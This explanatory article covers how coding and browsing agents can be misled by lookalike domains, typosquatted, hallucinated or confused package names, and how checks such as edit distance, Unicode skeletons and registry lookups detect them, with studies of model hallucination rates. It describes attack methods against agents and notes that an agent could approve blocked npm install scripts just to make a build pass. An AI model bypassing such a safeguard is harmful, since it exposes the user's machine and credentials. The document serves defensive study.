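# How browsing and coding agents should handle lookalike domains and package names

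## How agents use names, and how names are imitated

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Coding agents write and run programs, while browsing agents open websites, fill in forms and buy things. Both reach most of what they need by name. A coding agent that needs a charting library puts the library's name into an install command, and a browsing agent that has to pay a bill opens the biller's web address. A name doesn't prove who controls the package or website. Package and domain names go, with few exceptions, to whoever claims them first, so an attacker can claim one that resembles a trusted name, or one that people and programs are likely to ask for by mistake.

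Imitated names are an old problem. In 2001 two researchers at the Technion in Israel registered a variant of microsoft.com containing Cyrillic letters, to show that it could be done. The defences that followed were designed for people, who might mistype or misread a name. Language models now do much of the reading and typing. They also produce names of their own, some of which are hallucinated, meaning that no package, repository or domain existed under that name when the model produced it.

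### From an install command to running code

Programmers use packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people publish in a registry. A registry is a public store, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, from which anyone can install software by name.

When an agent working on a JavaScript project needs Express, a widely used package for building web servers, the model writes `npm install express`. The agent's software passes that line to the command shell, which starts npm, a package manager that fetches packages from the registry of the same name. npm requests the registry's record for that exact name, which lists the published versions and where to download them. It picks a version, usually the newest that the project's settings permit, downloads and unpacks it, and then does the same for every package that Express depends on, and for their dependencies in turn. One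 name in the agent's text can therefore bring in dozens of packages that the agent never named. npm never checks that a package is the one the agent intended. If the agent misspells a name, npm returns an error only if nobody has registered the misspelling, and otherwise installs the package registered under it.

A package may also contain an install script, which is code that runs automatically during installation. Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine, but GitHub, which runs npm, says attackers use them to steal credentials without waiting for someone to run the package's own code. For years npm ran these scripts by default. As GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) describes, npm version 12 changed this in July 2026, and a dependency's scripts now run only if the project allows them. Under the procedure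 in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), a developer lists the pending scripts and approves or denies them package by package, and npm saves the decisions in package.json, the file that records a project's dependencies.

The new default blocks install scripts, which are the quickest way for a malicious package to run code on a machine. The package's ordinary code still runs as soon as the project loads it, which may happen minutes later when a coding agent tests its work. An agent with shell access can also approve blocked scripts itself by running `npm approve-scripts`. If it does so just to get the build working, the default no longer protects the machine from those scripts.

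A companion command, npx, runs a package by name. For example, `npx eslint` starts ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript for errors. If the project already contains the package, npx runs that copy. Otherwise, according to npm's documentation, it fetches the package from the registry into a cache folder and runs it from there. npx can therefore run a package that nobody added to the project and that may not appear in package.json afterwards. It asks for confirmation before such a download, and the documentation gives mistyped names as the reason for this prompt. But it assumes "yes" when it runs without an interactive terminal or detects an automated build system, and agents often run commands this way. The version 12 default is little help here because npx is meant to run the package's code.

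If a project has no tool matching the word typed after npx, npx treats that word as the name of a package to fetch from the registry. Users tend to think of the word as a command, and many tools have a command whose name differs from the package's. Someone who knows only the command and runs it in a project that lacks the tool may therefore request a package that belongs to a stranger or that nobody has registered. A name that appears in documents or model output but that nobody has registered is an unclaimed name, and the first person to register it decides what those requests will fetch.

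### From a web address to the site that answers

MDN's *What is a URL?*, an introduction for web developers, calls the first part of an address such as `https://login.example.com/account?lang=en#billing` the scheme. Here it is https, which sets the protocol for the exchange. The browser looks up the host name, login.example.com, in the domain name system, the internet's directory, to get a numeric address, and connects to the computer there. It then sends that computer the path (/account) and the parameters (lang=en), and the computer's operator decides what they mean. The anchor, #billing, stays in the browser and only marks a spot on the page.

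The registrable domain, here example.com, is the part of the host name that someone buys and controls, so it shows who is in charge. Its owner can put any labels in front of it, such as "login" or even "paypal.com", which is why host names have to be read from the right. In paypal.com.example.net, the registrable domain is example.net; "paypal" and "com" are labels its owner has added, and PayPal has no part in the site. The same owner could write `example.net/paypal.com`, where the familiar name is a path, or `https://paypal.com@example.net`, where everything between the slashes and the @ sign is a user name. *Guidelines for URL Display*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, treats all these parts as possible means of deception. It advises software to leave them out when a person has to decide whether to trust a site, and to show only the origin (scheme,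 host name and port) or the domain.

An agent reading a domain name from the right needs to know where the registrable domain starts, because registrable domains differ in length. In bbc.co.uk it has three labels instead of two, because the public registers names under co.uk. No algorithm can work this out from the text, so browsers rely on the Public Suffix List, which Mozilla volunteers maintain with submissions from domain registries. The list also covers some hosting services. WHATWG's *URL Standard*, the specification that browsers follow, gives whatwg.github.io as a registrable domain because github.io is on the list. Many unrelated people publish pages under github.io, and an agent that trusts the whole of it trusts all of them. The standard also cautions that copies of the list differ between programs, and recommends comparing whole origins where security depends on the answer.

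People are poor at judging web addresses. gHacks' *Chrome may soon only show the root domain name by default* cites a Google study in which only 25.8% of participants correctly judged addresses with long subdomains. Software can extract the registrable domain mechanically, and an agent can use such software, but it may not. Chromium warns even professional programmers against parsing addresses by hand because the rules are so easy to get wrong, and a model that judges an address by reading it is doing roughly that.

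### Whose mistake each imitation exploits

Typosquatting is registering a package or domain name that is a small misspelling of a real one, to catch people who mistype it. For example, arifrance.com swaps two letters of airfrance.com. It once took visitors to a site selling discount travel, and later to a warning from Air France. Package names can be imitated the same way. A model rarely misspells a well-known name itself, so an agent more often encounters typosquatting by reading a misspelling in the user's request, a project file or a web page, which it may then copy.

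Other imitations are designed from the start to fool the reader. Combosquatting adds a plausible word to a correctly spelled real name. Chromium's example is google-update.com, which users are supposed to recognise as not belonging to Google. But companies sometimes register such names themselves, so careful reading alone cannot show whether a name is genuine.

A homograph is a name that looks like another because some of its characters are lookalikes. Ordinary keyboard characters can be enough, since "rn" looks like "m" in many fonts and "vv" looks like "w". Other alphabets supply closer matches, and Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* gives the example of ebаy.com with a Cyrillic а. The two names differ clearly once encoded, because browsers look up domain names in plain Latin letters, digits and hyphens, and convert any label that contains other characters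 into Punycode, an encoding that begins with "xn--". Legitimate domains with accents or non-Latin scripts are encoded this way too, so Punycode alone doesn't indicate an imitation. The Austrian railways' öbb.at, for example, becomes xn--bb-eka.at. Chrome normally displays the readable form but shows the encoded one when its rules flag a likely imitation, so an all-Cyrillic double of apple.com appears as xn--80ak6aa92e.com.

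In dependency confusion, the package name is correct, but the package manager fetches the package from the wrong registry. For example, a company might keep an internal package, acme-utils, at version 1.2.0 in a private registry. If an outsider publishes a package with the same name in the public registry and numbers it 99.0.0, a package manager that checks both registries and prefers the higher version will install the outsider's code. The security researcher Alex Birsan publicized the method in February 2021, after using it with harmless code to get into more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft.

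Slopsquatting is registering a package name because language models hallucinate it. The word combines "AI slop", meaning low-grade machine-made content, with "typosquatting". Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, suggested it in April 2025 in a conversation with the software developer Andrew Nesbitt, who then spread it on the social network Mastodon. They had been discussing registries' logs of requests for packages that do not exist, which would show a defender or an attacker which missing names are in demand. A well-known example is huggingface-cli, the name of a command from the AI company Hugging Face. The package containing the command is called huggingface_hub, but models generated instructions to install huggingface-cli, which did not exist as a package until the researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty one under that name. The models had confused a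 command with a package, a mistake that is also easy to make with npx. Hallucinated names are more useful to an attacker than typing errors because a model can repeat the same invented name to many users, and anyone can find out which names it invents by prompting it.

The counterpart on the web is the phantom domain, a hallucinated domain that an attacker has registered or could register. Suppose a bank's real site is northbank.example. A model trained on many banks' addresses, when asked for the login page, might generate northbank-login.example, which follows a common pattern but is wrong. (Internet standards reserve names ending in .example for illustrations, so nobody can buy them.) The attacker doesn't need to send a message or plant a link, because the model supplies the address on its own.

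These kinds overlap. The invented bank address is also an added-word name, and a model trained on leaked company code could in principle suggest an internal package name, creating an opening for dependency confusion. Whose mistake is involved still matters, because a remedy for one mistake may do nothing for another. Configuring registries correctly stops dependency confusion but doesn't help with a misread address. Checking that a package exists catches a hallucinated name only if nobody, including an attacker, has registered it.

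### When an agent does the reading

How an agent reads a name depends on how its makers built it. A language model takes in text as tokens, numbered chunks that are often several characters long. The Cyrillic а has a different character code from the Latin one, so the false ebаy.com reaches the model as a different sequence from the real one, even though the two look alike on a screen. This gives the model an advantage over a person, if it uses it. Two swapped letters inside a long word are harder for the model to notice, because it does not receive the letters one by one. Agents that work from screenshots lose the advantage with homographs such as ebаy.com, and their screenshots may not include an address bar. They also see only the visible text of a link, which can read "paypal.com" while the link leads somewhere else. An agent that reads the page's code can see both the text and the destination.

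Agents also bypass safeguards that rely on human habits, such as the npx prompt and password managers. According to Chromium, a password manager automatically fills in a password only on the exact domain it belongs to. An agent that holds the password as text and types it into the form skips this check. Chrome's full-page warning about lookalike addresses works partly by comparing a new site with those the user has visited recently, but an agent that starts each task in a fresh browser has no recent visits to compare.

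A coding agent usually runs under a developer's account and can reach the access keys on that machine. Anything it installs gets the same access. Personal agents create a similar exposure for people who have never used a command line. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Dots compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, lists logins, emails and calendar events among the things Dots and Muse can access. According to Forlini, OpenAI measures Dots on chores such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Unsubscribing can mean following links that strangers have sent.

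The companies' main answer so far is to ask the user to approve risky actions. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse asks for approval before more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Meta's executives acknowledged that when agents ask more often, people start approving requests by reflex. Even an attentive user can judge only what the request displays, and "Sign in to your bank?" looks the same whether the agent has opened the bank's site or a phantom domain, unless the request also shows the registrable domain.

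## What a name alone can reveal

Before an agent installs a package or opens a site, its software can run a few quick checks. It can measure how close the name is to one it already trusts, look for characters that resemble others, check whether the name exists, and read what a registry publishes about it. What each check can reveal depends largely on arithmetic and on who controls the data.

### Counting edits

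The usual measure of closeness is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. A program computes it by filling in a grid, where each cell holds the distance between the opening characters of the two names. The value of a cell is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the two characters differ (a substitution). The names airfrance and arifrance differ only in their first three letters, so a small grid is enough:

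| | (start) | a | r | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| i | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, 2. A typist can swap two letters in a single slip, but the swap counts as two edits, so a checker that only looks for names one edit away misses this imitation of Air France. Some programs therefore count a swap as one edit, and Chromium's code has a separate test for swaps.

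If names can contain 26 letters, ten digits and the hyphen, an eight-character name has at most 621 neighbours, meaning names one edit away. Substitutions give 8 × 36 = 288. Insertions give 9 × 37 = 333 combinations, since there are nine gaps and 37 possible characters. Eight of these are duplicates, because inserting a second copy of a character before or after the original gives the same name, so 325 remain. Deletions add at most eight, and fewer if the name has a doubled character. A large company could watch all of these names. At distance 2, substitutions alone produce 36,288 names and insertions alone another 58,681, not counting names that combine a substitution with an insertion.

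Real package names crowd together because people build them from the same short words and abbreviations. If people picked names at random, most of these neighbouring names would be unregistered, because there are about 3.5 trillion possible eight-character names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) examined 104 names that all five models in his study had hallucinated. He found that 81 of them were within two edits of a registered package on npm, which has about 4.2 million names, or PyPI, which has about 857,000. Churilov decided that a match within two edits was not very informative and used a limit of one edit instead, which matched 54.

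Even a match at an edit distance of 1 is evidence of a mistake only to the extent that wrong names have close neighbours more often than correct ones do, and many correct names have them too. React and Preact, for example, are both legitimate JavaScript libraries, and their package names are one deletion apart.

Because many domain names are similar, browsers compare a site's domain with only a short list. An older version of Chromium's code looks for a match among 500 top domains, within an edit distance of one. Chrome also ignores pairs that differ only in their final digits, since a1.example and a2.example may well be related. Even so, Chromium's *“Lookalike” Warnings in Google Chrome* says that lookalike domains are often not malicious, and describes disabling checks that turn out to flag the wrong sites.

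A short list of legitimate domains protects only the names on it. In *DomainLynx*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2025) surveyed earlier detection systems, whose lists ranged from 246 to 10,000 entries. A regional bank is unlikely to be on any of them. Edit distance also misses whole kinds of imitation. Chiba and colleagues give the examples of eggsample.com, which sounds like example.com when read aloud but is three edits away, and example.shop, which changes only the ending. Adding a word can also put a name far from the original, as with google-update.com, which is seven edits from google.com.

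### Comparing what characters look like

Edit distance treats all substitutions alike. An all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре" is five edits from the Latin "scope", as far away as a word with no letters in common, although the two look identical in many fonts. Catching it requires data on which characters resemble which. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard numbering of the world's characters, publishes such data in its Technical Standard 39, together with a method for using them. The method reduces each name to a "skeleton" in four steps:

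1. Split accented characters into a plain letter and a separate accent, so that é becomes e followed by an accent mark.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible, such as a zero-width space.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype, a standard representative of everything that looks like it. The Cyrillic а becomes a Latin a, the digit 1 becomes a lowercase l, and œ becomes the two letters o and e.
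4. Repeat the splitting from step 1, in case a replacement introduced a new accented character.

Two names are confusable if their skeletons are equal. (For right-to-left text, the method first puts the characters in display order.) A fake "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, a hidden zero-width space and a 1 in place of the l still has the skeleton "paypal". The method also works within one alphabet. The prototype of m is the pair rn, so microsoft and rnicrosoft have the same skeleton.

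That replacement can also cause false alarms, because modem and modern have the same skeleton. *confusable detection without nfkc*, a survey of existing tools by the developer paultendo, describes one implementation that drops the m rule to reduce false alarms, and so presumably fails to flag rnicrosoft. The Unicode Consortium also accepts that its method treats resemblance as transitive. If A looks like B and B looks like C, then A counts as looking like C, even when it doesn't. Measuring how similar two characters look would be more accurate, but it would be slower and require more data.

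The skeleton check can miss a homograph for two reasons. First, its table is incomplete. The table covers 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, but the same developer's *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* lists 793 more that resemble Latin letters in common fonts. Some of these come from scripts that fell out of use in antiquity, such as Nabataean, and a browser can reject them on other grounds. Second, splitting é in step 1 leaves the accent in the skeleton, so googlé doesn't match google unless the software also strips accents.

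The agent also needs the genuine name for comparison, because a skeleton by itself doesn't show that anything is wrong. The Unicode Consortium warns against using a skeleton as a cleaned-up address, and against storing skeletons without recomputing them when the tables change.

### Mixed alphabets and what browsers display

A mixed-script check needs only the suspect name. It looks up which scripts each character belongs to and tests whether any one script covers them all. Digits and hyphens are common to all scripts, so they don't affect the result. The Unicode Consortium illustrates this with four versions of "Circle". The version in Latin letters passes, but "Сirсlе", with three Cyrillic letters among the Latin ones, fails. An all-Cyrillic version passes, and so does "Circ1e", which has a digit in place of a letter. The check therefore catches the crudest homographs, which mix scripts,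 but misses those written entirely in another script or entirely in Latin characters.

A strict ban on mixing scripts would also raise false alarms. Japanese ordinarily combines several scripts, often alongside Latin words, and a brand may be styled Toys-Я-Us. The standard therefore defines levels of strictness. "Highly restrictive" permits Latin with Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. "Moderately restrictive" also permits Latin with most other widely used scripts, except Cyrillic and Greek, which have the most Latin lookalikes.

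Chrome combines these tests to decide when to show a domain in Punycode. According to Chromium's description, it examines each label of the host name separately and shows Punycode if the label contains a character that Technical Standard 39 doesn't allow in identifiers, or one on Chrome's own blocklist. It then checks for mixed scripts at roughly the "highly restrictive" level, for digits from more than one numbering system, and for invisible or oddly used marks.

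Chrome displays a label in encoded form if all its letters are Cyrillic ones that look Latin, unless the domain's ending is itself Cyrillic or, like .ru and .ua, hosts many Cyrillic names. The ending matters because thousands of ordinary words have a lookalike in the other alphabet. The Unicode Consortium points out that "circle" has one, so a test based only on whether a lookalike exists would flag many legitimate names. Near the end of its checks, Chrome strips the accents from the registrable domain, computes its skeleton and compares it with those of the top domains.

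Applied to five names, the checks give these results:

| Name | Edit distance from the real name | Mixed scripts | Same skeleton | Chrome's address bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ebаy.com with a Cyrillic а | 1 | yes | yes | Punycode |
| ѕсоре.com, all Cyrillic before the dot | 5 | no | yes | Punycode |
| googlé.com | 1 | no | only without the accent | Punycode |
| rnicrosoft.com | 2 | no | yes | as written |
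| google-update.com | 7 | no | no | as written |

Punycode can't help with the last two, because they contain no non-ASCII characters to encode. Chrome shows a full-page warning for some of the names that pass its display rules, based on a comparison of their skeletons with those of the top 500 domains and of sites the user visits often.

Firefox was more permissive for years. Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* describes the rules Firefox adopted in 2012, which displayed an all-Cyrillic "scope" in readable form. Mozilla argued that only registries can stop their customers from deceiving each other, and that browsers shouldn't treat non-Latin scripts as second class. An agent's developer faces the same choice. Refusing every non-Latin domain would stop most homographs but would make the agent useless for much of the web in Russian or Greek.

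These display rules also apply only to the browser's address bar. A link in an email or in a page's code reaches the agent as its author wrote it, so the agent's software has to run the checks itself. The problem is smaller for packages because PyPI and npm accept only unaccented Latin letters, digits and a few punctuation marks in new names, but lookalikes such as rn for m or 1 for l are still possible.

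### Asking whether the name exists

Common advice about hallucinated packages is to check that a package exists before installing it. The agent's software looks up the name in the registry, which returns status code 200 if there is an entry and 404 if there is none.

Schipper (2026) shows in *Slopsquatting* that a package name can exist on PyPI and still be the wrong one. A model asked for a Python tool to extract tables from PDF files may suggest `pip install tabula`, but the PDF tool is called tabula-py. The tabula package formats plain-text tables and had its last release in November 2012. On September 2, 2026, Schipper looked up tabula, haystack, pil and faiss, and PyPI returned a 200 status code for all four, which confirms only that the names are registered. Someone who installs haystack to build applications on language models gets a program that searches a computer's memory for data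 structures; the intended package is haystack-ai. The pil and faiss entries are long dormant, and the user nearly always wants pillow or faiss-cpu instead.

All four names belong to existing packages and were used in the wrong place, so none is hallucinated in the strict sense. Nothing suggests that their owners mean any harm. But looking up a hallucinated name that an attacker has registered gives the same 200. Schipper took his examples from a paper by Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu, who found that half of the names their trained detector flagged were already on PyPI. Edit distance wouldn't have caught the mistake here either, since tabula is three insertions away from tabula-py. npm replaces some malicious packages with empty placeholders, so a 200 may even come from one of those.

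A 404 can be just as misleading, because code legitimately contains names that no registry lists. `@ember/service` is a correct import in Ember, a JavaScript framework, which supplies it from inside its main package. npm has no separate entry for it, and no outsider can create one because the Ember organisation owns every name that begins with @ember/. In Python, the name in an import statement often differs from the package's name. A program with `import cv2`, for example, needs the package opencv-python. Churilov counted such imports as hallucinations in earlier versions of his study. Correcting this removed between 144 and 207 mentions per model from the count, the largest single correction for each. This matters to an agent because a name can be right in an import statement but wrong in an install command. `from PIL import Image` is correct Python for using pillow, but it can lead an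 agent to run `pip install pil` by mistake.

Schipper found both errors in his own records. His coding agents proposed 34 different packages in August 2026, and the only one that returned a 404 was a tool he had written but never published. The first version of his script also mistook the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" in the agents' prose for package names, and all three were registered packages. Records from one developer's laptop can't establish an error rate, but they show how easily each error arises.

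Churilov treated only a 404 as evidence that a package was absent, and classed rate limits, server errors and timeouts as unknown. He also required two different lookup methods to agree in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. An agent in the middle of a task will rarely be so thorough, so it should not treat a single failed request as proof that a package is missing. Even a correct answer can go out of date, because an attacker may register the package name or web address the next day.

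### Publisher, age, downloads and source link

Some of the other information in a package's registry entry helps where the existence check fails. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, built a detector that reads a package's age, number of releases, author and summary from PyPI. They ran it on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. On prompts about obscure or invented libraries, it raised ten alarms that an existence check alone could not have raised. All ten came from just two packages, both recently registered and without a named author.

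Hillah and colleagues estimate a probability of about 30% that such a package is a trap or a model's invention. They stress that both packages may be honest young projects, and that the alarm is a reason to look more closely, not to block. They also report a significance test with p = 0.002, but it counts the ten alarms as separate observations even though they came from only two packages, so the result is little evidence of how the method would do on others.

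An attacker also controls much of this record. The author field on PyPI is free text, so anyone can enter a famous company's name. The account that uploaded the package is better evidence, because the registry records it. But an attacker can open an account under a similar name, or steal a maintainer's login and publish from the genuine account.

Age takes longer to fake, but someone can register a name, leave a harmless package there for a year and then release a malicious version, or take over a project that its owner has abandoned. The registration date doesn't show who controls the name now or what the latest release contains. It also doesn't show whether the package is the one the user wanted. For example, tabula has been on PyPI since at least 2012, but it is the wrong package for a user who wanted the PDF tool.

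Download counts are easier to manipulate. Registries count requests for files, which a script can make, and even a count nobody has manipulated includes automated builds and mirror sites. In slopsquatting, someone registers a package name that models have hallucinated. If models keep recommending that name, people and agents will download the package, and these genuine downloads will make it look popular.

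A package's link to its source code is easy to fake because the publisher supplies it. The link can point to a well-known project that has no connection with the package, and an agent that follows it will find years of genuine work by other people. PyPI now separates the details it has verified from those the publisher only entered. A mention of the package in the project's own documentation is stronger evidence, because an impostor would have had to change the documentation as well.

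Websites offer similar signals with similar weaknesses. Privacy services often hide who registered a domain, and an attacker can get an old domain by buying one that has expired. A valid HTTPS certificate usually proves only that the site's operator controls the domain, which is also true of an impostor using a lookalike domain.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when bad names are rare. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that one request in 1,000 involves a bad name, that a detector catches 95% of bad names, and that its false alarm rate, the share of legitimate names it flags, is 2%. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are bad and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 legitimate ones, which is 1,998. Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are real:

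95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

So fewer than one alarm in twenty is real. An agent that refuses every flagged name will mostly refuse legitimate work, and one that asks the user each time will encourage them to approve by reflex. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more bad names. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms only to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half.

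The result also depends heavily on where the names come from. In a month-long test, Chiba and colleagues' system flagged 34,359 of 2.09 million new domains as imitations, or 1.6%. If bad names were that common among an agent's requests, about 44% of the warnings from the detector in the illustration would be correct. The 1.6% figure is based on the system's own classifications, and new domains are probably riskier than the sites most people ask an agent to visit. Still, an address in an unexpected email deserves more suspicion than one the user has saved, even if both score the same on every name check.

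Combining checks can make it more likely that a flagged name is bad, if the checks' errors are independent. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, about 69% of the names that both flagged would be bad. Metadata checks rarely make independent errors. A package published yesterday has a single release and few downloads whoever wrote it, so checks on age, releases and downloads will all wrongly flag the same legitimate new package.

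## How often models invent package names

The share of an agent's alarms that are real depends on how often it encounters bad names. The best estimates for hallucinated package names come from two studies, about two years apart, that asked models the same programming questions. The best models of 2026 invented package names about as often as the best models of 2024.

### Sixteen models from 2023 and 2024

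Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of frequently downloaded packages. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, for 30 runs of 19,200 prompts each and a total of 576,000 code samples.

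Spracklen and colleagues collected package names from any install commands in the answers, then asked the model two more questions: which packages the code required, and which would help with the original task. They didn't use import statements because those give module names, which can differ from package names. They compared the collected names with lists of everything on PyPI and npm on January 10, 2024, and counted any missing name as hallucinated.

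The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were hallucinated, with 205,474 different invented names among them. The 19.7% is a share of package mentions, although later accounts sometimes present such percentages as shares of code samples. There were nearly four mentions per sample. The two most quoted figures, 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, are also shares of mentions. Both match the simple average of the rates in the individual runs, so a model that listed few packages counts as much as one that listed many.

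Rates in single runs ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in Python to 35.71% for CodeLlama 7B, a small open model from Meta, in JavaScript. The 3.59% figure covers only Python, though it is often cited as the lowest rate of any model. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 4.00% in JavaScript and 3.76% for the two languages combined. Overall, the rate was higher in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%).

To see how often invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a hallucinated name and ran each one ten more times. They found that 43% of the names came back in all ten runs, 58% came back more than once, and 39% never came back. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives the first two figures as about 45% and 60%. These figures describe names that a model had already invented once in reply to exactly the same prompt. Two users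 seldom word a request identically, so a given name is probably less likely to reach a second person than these figures suggest.

The settings may also have encouraged repetition. A model chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The main runs used a temperature of 0.01 for the package questions, at which a model nearly always picks its most probable token. If the reruns did the same, some of the repetition is to be expected. Very high temperatures made hallucinated names far more common, and GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8% at its maximum temperature. But restricting a model to its most probable tokens also raised the rate slightly, so a hallucinated name is evidently often the model's most probable answer rather than a result of random sampling.

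Different models mostly invented different names. In the study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model, even though several models came from the same families.

### The same prompts in 2026

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model answered each prompt once. Five answers were lost, leaving 199,840. He extracted package names from install commands and, unlike Spracklen and colleagues, also from import statements.

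He checked the names against the live registries on November 7 and 8, using the repeated lookups described above. Six months had passed by then and some names had changed status, so he compared each existing package's creation date with the time of the answer. He counted a name as correct if the package already existed when the model answered, and as a hallucination if somebody registered it afterward. About 1% of the hallucinated names had been registered afterward.

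| Model | Hallucination rate | Python | JavaScript | Answers with a hallucinated name | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

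The first three columns of percentages are shares of package mentions. The share of answers is lower because many answers mention no outside package. The rates imply roughly 144,000 mentions in the 199,840 answers. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by mentions and the lowest by answers, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Without those prompts, its share of answers rises to about 3.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest share.

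Measured by mentions, the differences between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are small enough to be chance. Haiku's lead over Sonnet, the larger model from the same company, is probably real, but Churilov has no explanation for it. In earlier versions of the paper, he attributed it partly to Haiku having extra time to reason, but he withdrew this when he found that his program had never turned that feature on.

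All five rates fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the commercial average of 5.2% from 2024, but the two studies collected names differently, so their rates are only roughly comparable. GPT-4 Turbo produced more than three mentions per sample, against an average of about 0.7 per answer in 2026. Spracklen and colleagues asked for lists of packages and required the reply to start with a package name, so a model could not properly answer that a task needed no packages. This probably raised the 2024 rates. Churilov's reliance on import statements may have raised his rates too. A difference of a percentage point between the years therefore means little, and the safest reading is that two years of progress on other coding skills brought no large improvement in how often models invent package names.

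In 2026, every model had a higher hallucination rate in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, the reverse of the earlier result. Churilov suggests that models make more mistakes in Python because its package names mix hyphens, underscores, dots and single words. Part of the gap may come from how Churilov counted hallucinations. A JavaScript import normally contains the package's name, but a Python import can use a different name. Churilov matched Python imports to packages with a table that covers only about 1,157 common imports, so rarer mismatches still count as hallucinations.

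DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, has a hallucination rate similar to those of commercial models, which suggests that the best open models have caught up, though this is only one model. Small open models remain much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight of them to list packages for four programming languages and checked the names against registry lists from March 2026. Hallucination rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's rate was about 20 percentage points lower. A developer who runs a small model on a laptop to save money or keep code private should expect rates like these rather than the ones Churilov found.

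The five models Churilov tested had 104 invented package names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different names in his data, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 hallucinated mentions, or 42%. Someone who registered one of them could reach users of every model in the study. Outsiders cannot register four of them, however, because those names begin with @ember/, an npm scope that only its owners can publish to.

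### Why 127 shared names became 104

Two older figures from Churilov's study are still widely quoted: all five models invented the same 127 package names, and 53 of those names were open to registration. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, replaced the first figure and dropped the second.

The figure of 127 did not match his own records. It combined 109 PyPI names with 18 npm names, but a recount of the stored answers found 121 PyPI names, so the old method should have produced 139. The live check then removed 33 of the 121. Of these, 26 came only from correct import statements, three belonged to existing packages, one was a fragment that his program had mistaken for a name, and three he could not settle. On npm, two of the 18 names belonged to existing packages.

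The 53 came from outside reviewers of the old list. The security company Socket judged 12 of the npm names open to registration. PyPI's security team reported that 41 of the PyPI names were open under its naming rules and list of prohibited names, but did not identify them. Nobody can tell from the published figures how many of the 41 Churilov has since removed. He has asked PyPI for the list and gives no new estimate.

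The same corrections lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth, but their effect on the shared list was more serious. Import names of real packages made up 54 of the 2,299 PyPI names that Churilov at first suspected (2%) and 26 of the 121 names on the shared PyPI list (21%). Good models agree on correct code, so keeping only the names that all of them produced removed most one-off inventions but kept nearly half of the false positives. A list of errors common to several models therefore needs more careful checking than a list from one model, even though agreement between models makes it look more reliable.

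Djire and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations wrongly counted Python's built-in modules as hallucinated packages. These modules, such as os and json, need no installation and have no entry on PyPI. Counting them as hallucinated raised the average Python hallucination rate of the eight models in their study from 24.7% to 32.3% under ordinary settings, and by 9.4 points with one of the defences they tested. Churilov's evaluation did not make this mistake, since none of the names he had suspected was a built-in module.

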